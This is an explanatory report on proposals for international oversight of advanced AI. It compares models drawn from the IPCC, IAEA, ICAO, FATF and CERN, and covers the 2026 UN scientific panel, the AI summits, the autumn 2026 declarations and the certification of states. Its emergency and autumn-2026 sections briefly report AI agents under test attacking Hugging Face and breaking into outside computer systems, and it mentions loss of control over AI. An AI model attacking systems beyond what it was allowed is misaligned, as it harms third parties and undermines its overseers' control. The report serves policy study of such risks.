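# International oversight of advanced AI systems and its institutional models

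## Why oversight of advanced AI is proposed at the international level, and the models on offer

International oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement by which states jointly set rules for, examine or build the most capable AI systems. No existing organisation has authority over all the leading developers. In their literature review *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted forty-nine proposals for such an organisation, most of them modelled on older organisations. These models have included bodies for nuclear inspection, civil aviation, climate science and particle physics.

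### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody has agreed on a way to measure whether a model belongs to the frontier, as Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) point out in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University. The usual stand-in is compute, which means both the processing power used to train or run AI and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Compute is useful as a stand-in because outsiders can measure it and larger systems have generally been more powerful.

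A threshold is a level of compute or measured capability above which a rule applies. For instance, a law might require developers to report any training run above a set number of FLOP. A threshold like this becomes outdated quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the FLOP count, but part comes from better algorithms, which allow an equally capable model to be trained with fewer FLOP and so fall below the threshold.

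Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but they depend on imperfect tests. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed industry-wide limits on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Checking this requires evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators typically prompt the model with tasks meant to draw out particular abilities. They can find a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that none remains. Hausenloy and Dennis give the example of Stable Diffusion, a model built to generate images. Months after its release, outside researchers showed that with some further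 training it could also produce music by generating images that represent sound.

### Reasons for acting internationally

The most common argument for international oversight is that harm from AI crosses borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of essays on older international bodies by outside experts the company invited, gives the example of someone in one country misusing a system developed in a second to attack a third. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail even at home, since a state is affected by what other jurisdictions permit.

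The statistics behind this argument are weaker than its logic, and for now it rests more on what AI systems could do than on measured damage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a largely Chinese report from the World Internet Conference that favours a UN-centred framework, cites 11,079 attacks that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024. The agency counted all cyberattacks, whether or not AI played a part, and only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, affected more than one member state. The true cross-border share is probably higher, because an attacker abroad can hit a single country.

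Another worry is that competition discourages strict regulation. A government that expects military or economic gains from AI has a motive to regulate lightly, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Companies face similar pressure. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work and, as A News reports, has since cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, because a leading developer gains from rules that also slow its rivals. Still, its account suggests that a country that required such pauses alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage. Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law, adds in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that developers gravitate to the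 jurisdiction with the weakest rules, though he names no developer that has moved.

Most governments also could not examine a frontier model even if they wanted to, and signing a treaty would not give them qualified inspectors. Hausenloy and Dennis found expertise in AI safety and compute concentrated in a few companies, mostly American. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Hausenloy and Dennis argue that the UN lacks the expertise too, so it should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone for now.

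### The case against

Sceptics can point to tools that states already have. A state with a large market can require foreign firms to follow its rules if they want to sell there, and one that controls a key step in chip production can use export controls. Some lawyers hold that existing international law, including the law on human rights and state responsibility, already covers AI, though Maas and Villalobos note that states have had mixed success in extending old rules to submarines and cyberwar. Domestic laws have also had mixed effects abroad. The EU's data protection law changed practice around the world, but according to Huang, its AI Act has not yet done so.

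Markets might provide some oversight, since business customers want dependable systems and auditors are willing to sell assurance. But Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter article written after the UN General Assembly of September 2026, describes an assurance industry that wants to audit models against a globally recognised benchmark, and no such benchmark exists. Private auditing therefore seems to need a public standard first. Deterrence, in which each state restrains its rivals by threatening to retaliate, would need no institution, but it requires knowing who was responsible for any harm. It also does little to prevent accidents or to deter criminals who expect to stay hidden.

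The objection to global bodies with the best historical support is that they are slow. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and it adopted its first document on safeguards (accounting, inspections and monitoring for nuclear material) in 1961. It took a leading role against proliferation only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. Frontier models, by contrast, go out of date in about a year. Broad forums also tend to settle on whatever their least willing member will accept. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds the danger of capture by industry, and one critic whom Maas and Villalobos discuss expects central control over frontier models to entrench the companies that already lead.

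Slowness, however, is mostly a problem with treaties. Julia Morse, who wrote the comparative chapter in the Microsoft volume, counts nearly 150 informal international bodies, more than twice as many as at the end of the Cold War. She describes how bank regulators, who had no treaty to amend, rewrote their common standards by 2011 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, though even that took about three years. The objections therefore apply strongly to a new treaty body with coercive powers and much less to a small group that pools test results, so a body's powers matter more than what it is called.

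### What states can give an institution

The first choice in designing an international institution is its mandate, because the mandate limits the other choices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may inform policy but not prescribe it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear technology and also polices its misuse.

A club of like-minded states decides faster than a broader body, but it may find outsiders hard to enlist later. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, began with 29 signatories, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country joined. The home governments of the American developers and of their closest partners are therefore outside it.

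States or the AI industry could fund an international AI body. Members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, pay in proportion to national income and review the shares every three years. One proposal in Maas and Villalobos's review would instead have AI companies fund a global regulator, with no conditions attached. Governments would not have to pay, but the regulator would depend on money from the firms it regulates.

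International institutions can get information through self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, through reviews of a state's policy by officials from other states, or through on-site inspections. States seldom accept the more intrusive methods without getting something in return. Morse attributes the IAEA's unusual access partly to a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons accepted monitoring in exchange for technology they could not otherwise have had.

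Whether a body's powers are binding or advisory is a poor guide to its strength. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty behind it. Since 2010 it has published lists of countries that fall short, and foreign banks respond by charging clients in those countries more and delaying their transactions. Morse judges this extremely effective. The IAEA, by contrast, can refer a state that breaks legal obligations to the UN Security Council. It did so with North Korea in 1993, but the Council called for compliance and for years did little else. FATF's advice is effective because banks act on it, and nobody yet knows whether buyers of AI would avoid a badly regulated country in the same way.

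### Seven models and four proposed institutions

Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals by what the institution would do. In the same year, Ho and colleagues started from eight functions that might be needed internationally and grouped them into four institutions. The table shows the two schemes side by side and follows Maas and Villalobos in placing the four institutions.

| Model | Task | Existing body | A proposal for AI | Institution in Ho and colleagues |
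|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish shared facts without prescribing policy | IPCC | Global AI Observatory, with an incident database and an annual report | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus | Bring governments towards a common response, often through non-binding norms | G20 | A forum in a neutral country that sets non-binding standards | None |
| Policy coordination | Align national rules and help states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies whether each state regulates AI adequately | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as standard-setter |
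| Enforcement | Prevent dangerous development, spread or use | IAEA | An authority for superintelligence that inspects systems and can restrict their deployment | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as monitor |
| Emergency response | Warn of crises, coordinate the reaction and keep relations stable | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | None |
| Joint research | Pool talent and equipment for a shared goal | CERN | A single international facility for advanced AI, with a ban on comparable work elsewhere | AI Safety Project |
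| Distribution of benefits | Give poorer or excluded states access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | A bargain in which the leading state shares technology and the others stop racing | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The Commission would have experts assess what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks, but it would struggle to find enough research to assess. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite for comparison had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on advanced AI was thin in 2023 and experts disagreed about basic matters. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel. The Governance Organization has two rows in the table because setting a standard and checking compliance are different jobs, and states that welcome help with the first may refuse the second. The Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to companies' models to make AI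 more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies might not grant the access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier models.

The Collaborative fits its row least well because it might develop AI as well as distribute it, which overlaps with joint research, and because membership could serve as a reward for states that accept regulation elsewhere. It would also have to spread the benefits of powerful general-purpose models without spreading their dangerous uses, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether it could.

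The models differ in how ready they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys proposals for governing AI through hardware and finds that they rely on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Without this technology, an enforcement body could do almost nothing, because its entire job is to verify compliance without relying on trust. A scientific commission could start work without it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will come under several overlapping bodies, with none in charge, rather than a single institution. Something like this already seems to be happening, since the UN and China each run their own organisation.

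### Two senses of emergency

The emergency-response row has drawn the fewest proposals, and the word itself covers two situations that call for different institutions.

An AI model can cause an emergency by failing in a system that many countries depend on, or by attacking computers it was never meant to access. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. When this happens, other states need to learn of it quickly and know which system is involved and how to contain it. Maas and Villalobos suggest the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent. For AI, the relevant information is about models, and developers hold most of it.

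AI can also help to fight an emergency that began elsewhere, and the standard example is a pandemic. Maas and Villalobos cover the use of AI against disease under joint research, and mention the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies as a model for warnings about AI. Fighting a pandemic with AI requires compute, capable models and data on who is ill, where they have been and whom they met. To prepare, a government or international body might put all of these under one authority in advance, which this report calls centralised capability. That authority would hold health records and travel histories, which are more sensitive than a developer's fault reports.

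The two kinds of emergency can coincide, for example if someone used AI to design a pathogen and health authorities used AI to find a treatment. Preparing for one can also make the other more likely. Ho and colleagues warn that models powerful enough to protect against dangerous AI may themselves carry an exceptional risk of misuse, and a store of such models would be as useful to a thief as to its owner.

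## Scientific panels, summits and declarations: what exists at the end of 2026

Governments have made the most progress on the two models that require the least of them, scientific consensus and political consensus. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every member state could discuss its findings, and several dozen leaders had signed calls for stronger oversight. None of these measures lets an international body inspect a developer or stop a training run. They can help settle disputed facts, and the lists of signatories give some idea of who might join a body with stronger powers.

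### How the IPCC reaches agreed findings

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments commission each assessment and begin by approving an outline of the chapters. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, which the governments elect, chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a range of regions and views.

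The authors, who work unpaid, write a first draft for outside experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. They must answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, which had 234 authors, drew more than 78,000 comments. The authors also grade their findings in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. A separate confidence scale reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Mistakes still get through. A 2007 report said the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a poorly supported claim taken from a campaign group's report, and the IPCC acknowledged the error only in 2010.

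Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers with the authors, line by line, and approve it by consensus. A single delegation can hold up a sentence, though the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. The main benefit of this step is that a government can hardly dispute a finding in later negotiations once it has approved it. The drawback is that awkward material gets cut from the summary. In Berlin in 2014, delegates objected to charts that showed emissions by countries' income level, and these appeared only in the longer parts of the report.

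This process takes years. Governments approved the outline of the IPCC's 2021 report in September 2017 and its summary in August 2021, and the report could use only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. The delay does limited harm in climate science because the main findings change slowly. Frontier models change much faster, so an AI panel that copied every step would publish findings about systems that most people had stopped using.

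### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) describes a panel of 40 experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity and, like the IPCC, cannot set rules or enforce standards. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's mandate does not cover military AI.

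The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after that vote. It could work this fast partly because its members don't negotiate their text with governments. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

The report's most quoted figure is that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. The same shares appear in a 2025 dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. If the panel relied on that dataset, the true shares could be somewhat different. Epoch also counted machines by location, though companies in other countries can rent them. But the gap is so large that better data would probably not change the main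 conclusion that an oversight body without the United States would miss most of the compute that matters.

The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments want reliable evidence before they legislate, but by the time they have it the technology has often moved on. The phrase had already appeared in the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that governments commissioned at the first AI summit in 2023. A team chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have named advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

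The Safety Report and the UN panel overlap a good deal. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, mainly its risks, and goes into more detail on technical methods for testing and controlling models. The UN panel also covers benefits such as drug discovery, and problems that matter most outside rich countries. One of its briefs stresses the need to test models in local languages, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles. The Safety Report has a longer record, but the UN panel has a better claim to speak to all governments because all of them could vote on its membership.

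Neither can make developers hand over anything. Climate scientists can measure temperatures directly, whereas companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. The UN panel found that developers still run many of the safety assessments of their own products. It also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines around the world, and found that their effectiveness had rarely been tested. The panel needs access to models, which only the companies can grant or national law can require, so a better review process would not solve the problem.

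### What the political forums can compel

The UN panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created together with the panel. The Dialogue is open to every UN member and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never joined any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, so its main use is to let those countries hear the evidence and state their concerns.

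A series of summits has run alongside the UN process. It began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Seoul summit in May 2024 brought together the G7, Singapore and companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Governments and companies planned to use the next summit, in Paris, to define levels of risk that would require international countermeasures.

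They did not do so. TVC News recounts that the Paris summit of February 2025 "went the other way" and that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called it a missed opportunity. The summit's text, reproduced in the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), deals mostly with wider access to AI, its energy use and its effect on jobs. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, supported it. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement as “Atlantic rift” on*, the British government found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

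At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The summits have gained supporters as their focus moved from frontier risks to spreading AI's benefits. Each host sets its own agenda and is not bound by promises made at earlier meetings. The Paris summit, for example, did not produce the definition of risk levels that had been promised earlier.

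The summits' most practical product is a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped "safety" from the name. The institutes compare methods and have tested models together, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they prompt it differently. The network has no authority over developers. A member institute can examine an unreleased model only if its national law gives it access or the company agrees.

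The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain. They have more latitude with private companies, because each state can either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or choose other measures. The treaty exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little to restrict a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house. States report to one another on how they carry out their obligations, and no international court enforces them. The United States signed in 2024, but the treaty's main duties do not bind it unless it ratifies.

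The UN Security Council could go much further, since it can impose obligations on every member state. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI could put everyone at risk, according to the Associated Press. The choice of speakers is open to criticism, since both men run companies that could gain from rules they help to shape. Altman himself had warned the G7 in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's* reports. But developers know things about unreleased models that nobody else could have told the Council. Their testimony is useful as long as governments can check it with someone independent, and at present few can. The veto is a bigger obstacle to action, because the United States and China are both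 permanent members and either could block a resolution that limited its own developers.

### Three calls in the autumn of 2026

After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, gives both figures in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* (2026). Three texts followed within about two months.

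Norway and Finland published the first on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany had signed by that date. The signatories ask for three things:

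- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

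The last request is the most ambitious in any of the three texts, and an institution that met it would combine several of the models described earlier. But the signatories commit only to exploring it. They also direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, without saying who would make it mandatory.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed about what signatories should do. French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, in person and by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, governments, developers and researchers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to draw on the work of the safety institutes' network. The evaluations would especially cover misuse for cyberattacks or for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control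 over AI systems. Signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A public repository could help substantially by letting outsiders compare models that companies now describe in their own terms, but this would depend on who decides which results are sensitive.

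NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the first signatories of the Paris Call as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. The governments of the United States and China had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French presidency called the text the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, but sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments around the Seoul summit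 in 2024. Those companies included Google and Meta, so the Paris Call was a step back in company participation.

Critics focused on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions. The commitments could still have some effect through national law, since a parliament can hold its government to a promise to clarify liability. Companies face no equivalent pressure unless a government turns their pledges into conditions.

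The third text came from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. It is an appeal by the two hosts, Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, and Berliner Zeitung points out that it is not an agreement and contains no firm funding pledges. Accounts of what it asks for differ. dpa-AFX quotes Guterres asking member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes his speech the same day, in which he asked them to develop the framework "within the next year". The second request is much more demanding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press it.

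The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot do this alone. Gill said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres also ruled out a single model for all countries and spoke of comparable assessments and shared terminology, WAM (2026) reports. This makes the framework easier to accept, but a country could also sign up, keep weak rules and describe them in the shared terms.

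The number of signatories has changed quickly, so any figure needs a date. Gill gave counts for the first two calls shortly before the Bridgetown summit, and Macron gave a newer count for the Paris Call in a video message to the summit.

| Text | At publication | Shortly before 23 November | On 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 21 September: 20 states and the European Commission | 32 states and the European Commission | No newer count |
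| Paris Call | 9 November: 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations | 17 states and 10 AI developers | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |
| Bridgetown call | 23 November: the two hosts | Not yet published | No list of signatories |

The 18 leaders in Macron's figure may represent fewer than 18 states, because two leaders from the same country can sign, as Finland's president and prime minister did in September.

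### Where the states stand

The United States has opposed sharing oversight with other countries more consistently than it has opposed oversight itself. It voted against the UN panel's membership and stayed out of the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting. At home, President Donald Trump brought executives together in September to sign an accord that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. Yet his administration has intervened directly in the release of models. In June it told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, which led the G7 to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme for allied countries and companies. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, Fried sees the instruction to Anthropic and the government-supervised release of OpenAI's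 GPT-5.6 as part of a wider expansion of national control.

These decisions suggest that the US government regards frontier AI as a strategic asset and would be reluctant to let an international body decide who may use it. It is more willing to deal with other powers one at a time, and in September it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

China has signed broad declarations more readily than calls for independent evaluation, and has put its main effort into its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it launched a year later. China also endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summit declarations. But it was not on the first lists of the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Call, which both ask for independent evaluation, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of Chinese or American commitments after Bridgetown.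 China's general support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it would let foreign experts test its models.

The EU supports more oversight but wants to depend less on foreign developers. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and the EU's own AI Act already binds companies that sell in its market. Macron argued at Bridgetown that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access. Then on 2 December he hosted a summit at which eight large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, agreed to cooperate on AI projects. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets "pour gagner la course"* (2026) quotes Macron saying that Europe can win the race. Von der Leyen justified the investment by pointing out that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced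 technology over the past year. The EU's two aims can conflict, because a government trying to catch up has less reason to accept rules that slow its own companies.

Britain and Japan have emphasised technical cooperation. The British prime minister joined Macron's meeting and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). He also plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways.

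Countries without frontier developers want both protection from AI and access to it. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch for foreign models, which she said should be a condition of purchase. Barbados alone is too small a market to impose such a condition. Many poorer countries would also struggle to respond if something went wrong. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

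The UN's answer so far is a network of 27 centres that train people in AI, and a proposed fund for the same purpose. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the Bridgetown text names no donors. Another proposal would let countries in the same region share advanced chips. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a more assertive option: middle powers could agree on common standards for buying AI and use their combined purchasing power. It warns that such a coalition would be hard to hold together, and that Washington could offer members individual deals to undermine an attempt to build a separate supply of AI. A state that badly needs access to the best models might well accept such a deal.

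## Common standards and the certification of states

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the states that meet them, whereas a declaration leaves each government to judge whether it has kept its own promises. National regulators would continue to license companies, and certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out this model in detail and names the body the International AI Organization.

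### From standard to trade penalty

The organization would first write standards with national regulators, companies and academics. In an example from Trager and colleagues, every state would require licences for training and releasing models above 10^24 FLOP, for firms that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would tell their regulator in advance which data and hardware they planned to use. Data centres would turn away unlicensed customers and report large training runs, so a regulator could check a developer's account against the data centre's records.

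Each state would then put the standards into its own law, in a form that suited its legal system. The organization's auditors would check both the text of the law and the state's ability to enforce it. They would examine the national regulator, which would oversee the models itself. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because foreign inspectors inside a leading laboratory could learn how to copy its work. The drawback is that auditors might certify a state without ever seeing its most dangerous model.

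The certificate would get its value from other states' trade rules. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified states, including goods that relied on such AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could stop exporting chips and models to those states. Governments often avoid punishing rule-breakers because they would lose trade, and each hopes that another will do it. In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these restrictions to earn a certificate, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would put its own at risk. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

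World trade law probably allows such restrictions. Governments may limit imports to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. A ban based on where a developer trained a model is harder to defend, because it would also keep out safe models. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to rules about how a product was made.

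### How aviation audits work

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets minimum safety standards and audits national authorities. Its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* assesses whether a state has an effective system of oversight, which includes laws, trained inspectors and regular surveillance of airlines. ICAO publishes a percentage score for each state. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, the worldwide average reached 69 per cent in 2025. States did worst at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections, all of which a state can fail at even if it has a good aviation law.

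ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so the penalties come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and can limit flights by a country's airlines if the regulator falls short. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes until September 2023. The EU bans airlines outright. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 154 banned airlines, including 126 from 16 countries that are banned because state oversight there is inadequate.

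The European Commission credits its list with encouraging countries to improve, though it offers no comparison with countries that did not risk being listed. Countries have improved at very different speeds. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026. Kyrgyzstan received help from Georgian, Turkish, Ukrainian and American experts after a 2016 audit, but its airlines left the EU list only in June 2026. The Commission cited 20 years of progress in the country's oversight. If AI oversight took that long to improve, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime.

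Trager and colleagues also point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had risen many thousandfold. The decline is weak evidence that audits work, because aircraft, engines and navigation improved enormously over the same period and ICAO made its audits compulsory only in 1999. The FAA had begun assessing foreign regulators in 1992, so a large market acted on its own before the international audit became compulsory.

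### What a FATF listing does

FATF checks states against 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review the state's laws and visit its authorities. They also assess 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators actually pursue money launderers. A state with poor results usually has about a year to improve before FATF considers listing it. States on the "grey" list have agreed to a plan for fixing their weaknesses. FATF asks its members to take stronger measures against states on the "black" list.

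Being listed can do a state great economic harm, but the harm is not certain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Countries with weak regulation may have other problems that deter investors, so the study used machine learning to select which of many other influences to control for. That makes the estimate more credible but cannot rule out a cause missing from the data. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined cross-border bank flows and found no general effect from blacklisting.

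FATF seems to have had more consistent success in changing laws. Julia Morse found in a 2019 study that listed states became more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF requires, partly because of market pressure. Compliance with the 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, according to FATF figures cited by Trager and colleagues. But FATF's 2022 review found that although 52 per cent of countries had the laws and structures needed to identify the real owners of companies, only 9 per cent were doing so effectively. An AI body that only counted statutes would miss this gap.

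### What an AI standard would contain

Aviation inspectors follow procedures agreed over decades. AI testers likewise need a standard that specifies which abilities to look for, how hard to try to bring them out, and which results should stop a release. The main binding example is the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk, a threshold ten times the one in Trager and colleagues' example. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that provides much of the detail.

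| Part of the standard | What it has to settle | EU rule for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Which dangerous abilities to test for, and what result stops a release | Developers must evaluate models, including through simulated attacks, and reduce the risks |
| Evaluator access | Whether outsiders may only send prompts or may also study the model's internal workings | The Commission can demand access for its own evaluation, and the code calls for independent evaluators in most cases |
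| Security | How well to protect a model against theft or tampering | Developers must adequately protect the model and the hardware that holds it |
| Incident reporting | What counts as serious, whom to tell and how quickly | Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets initial deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

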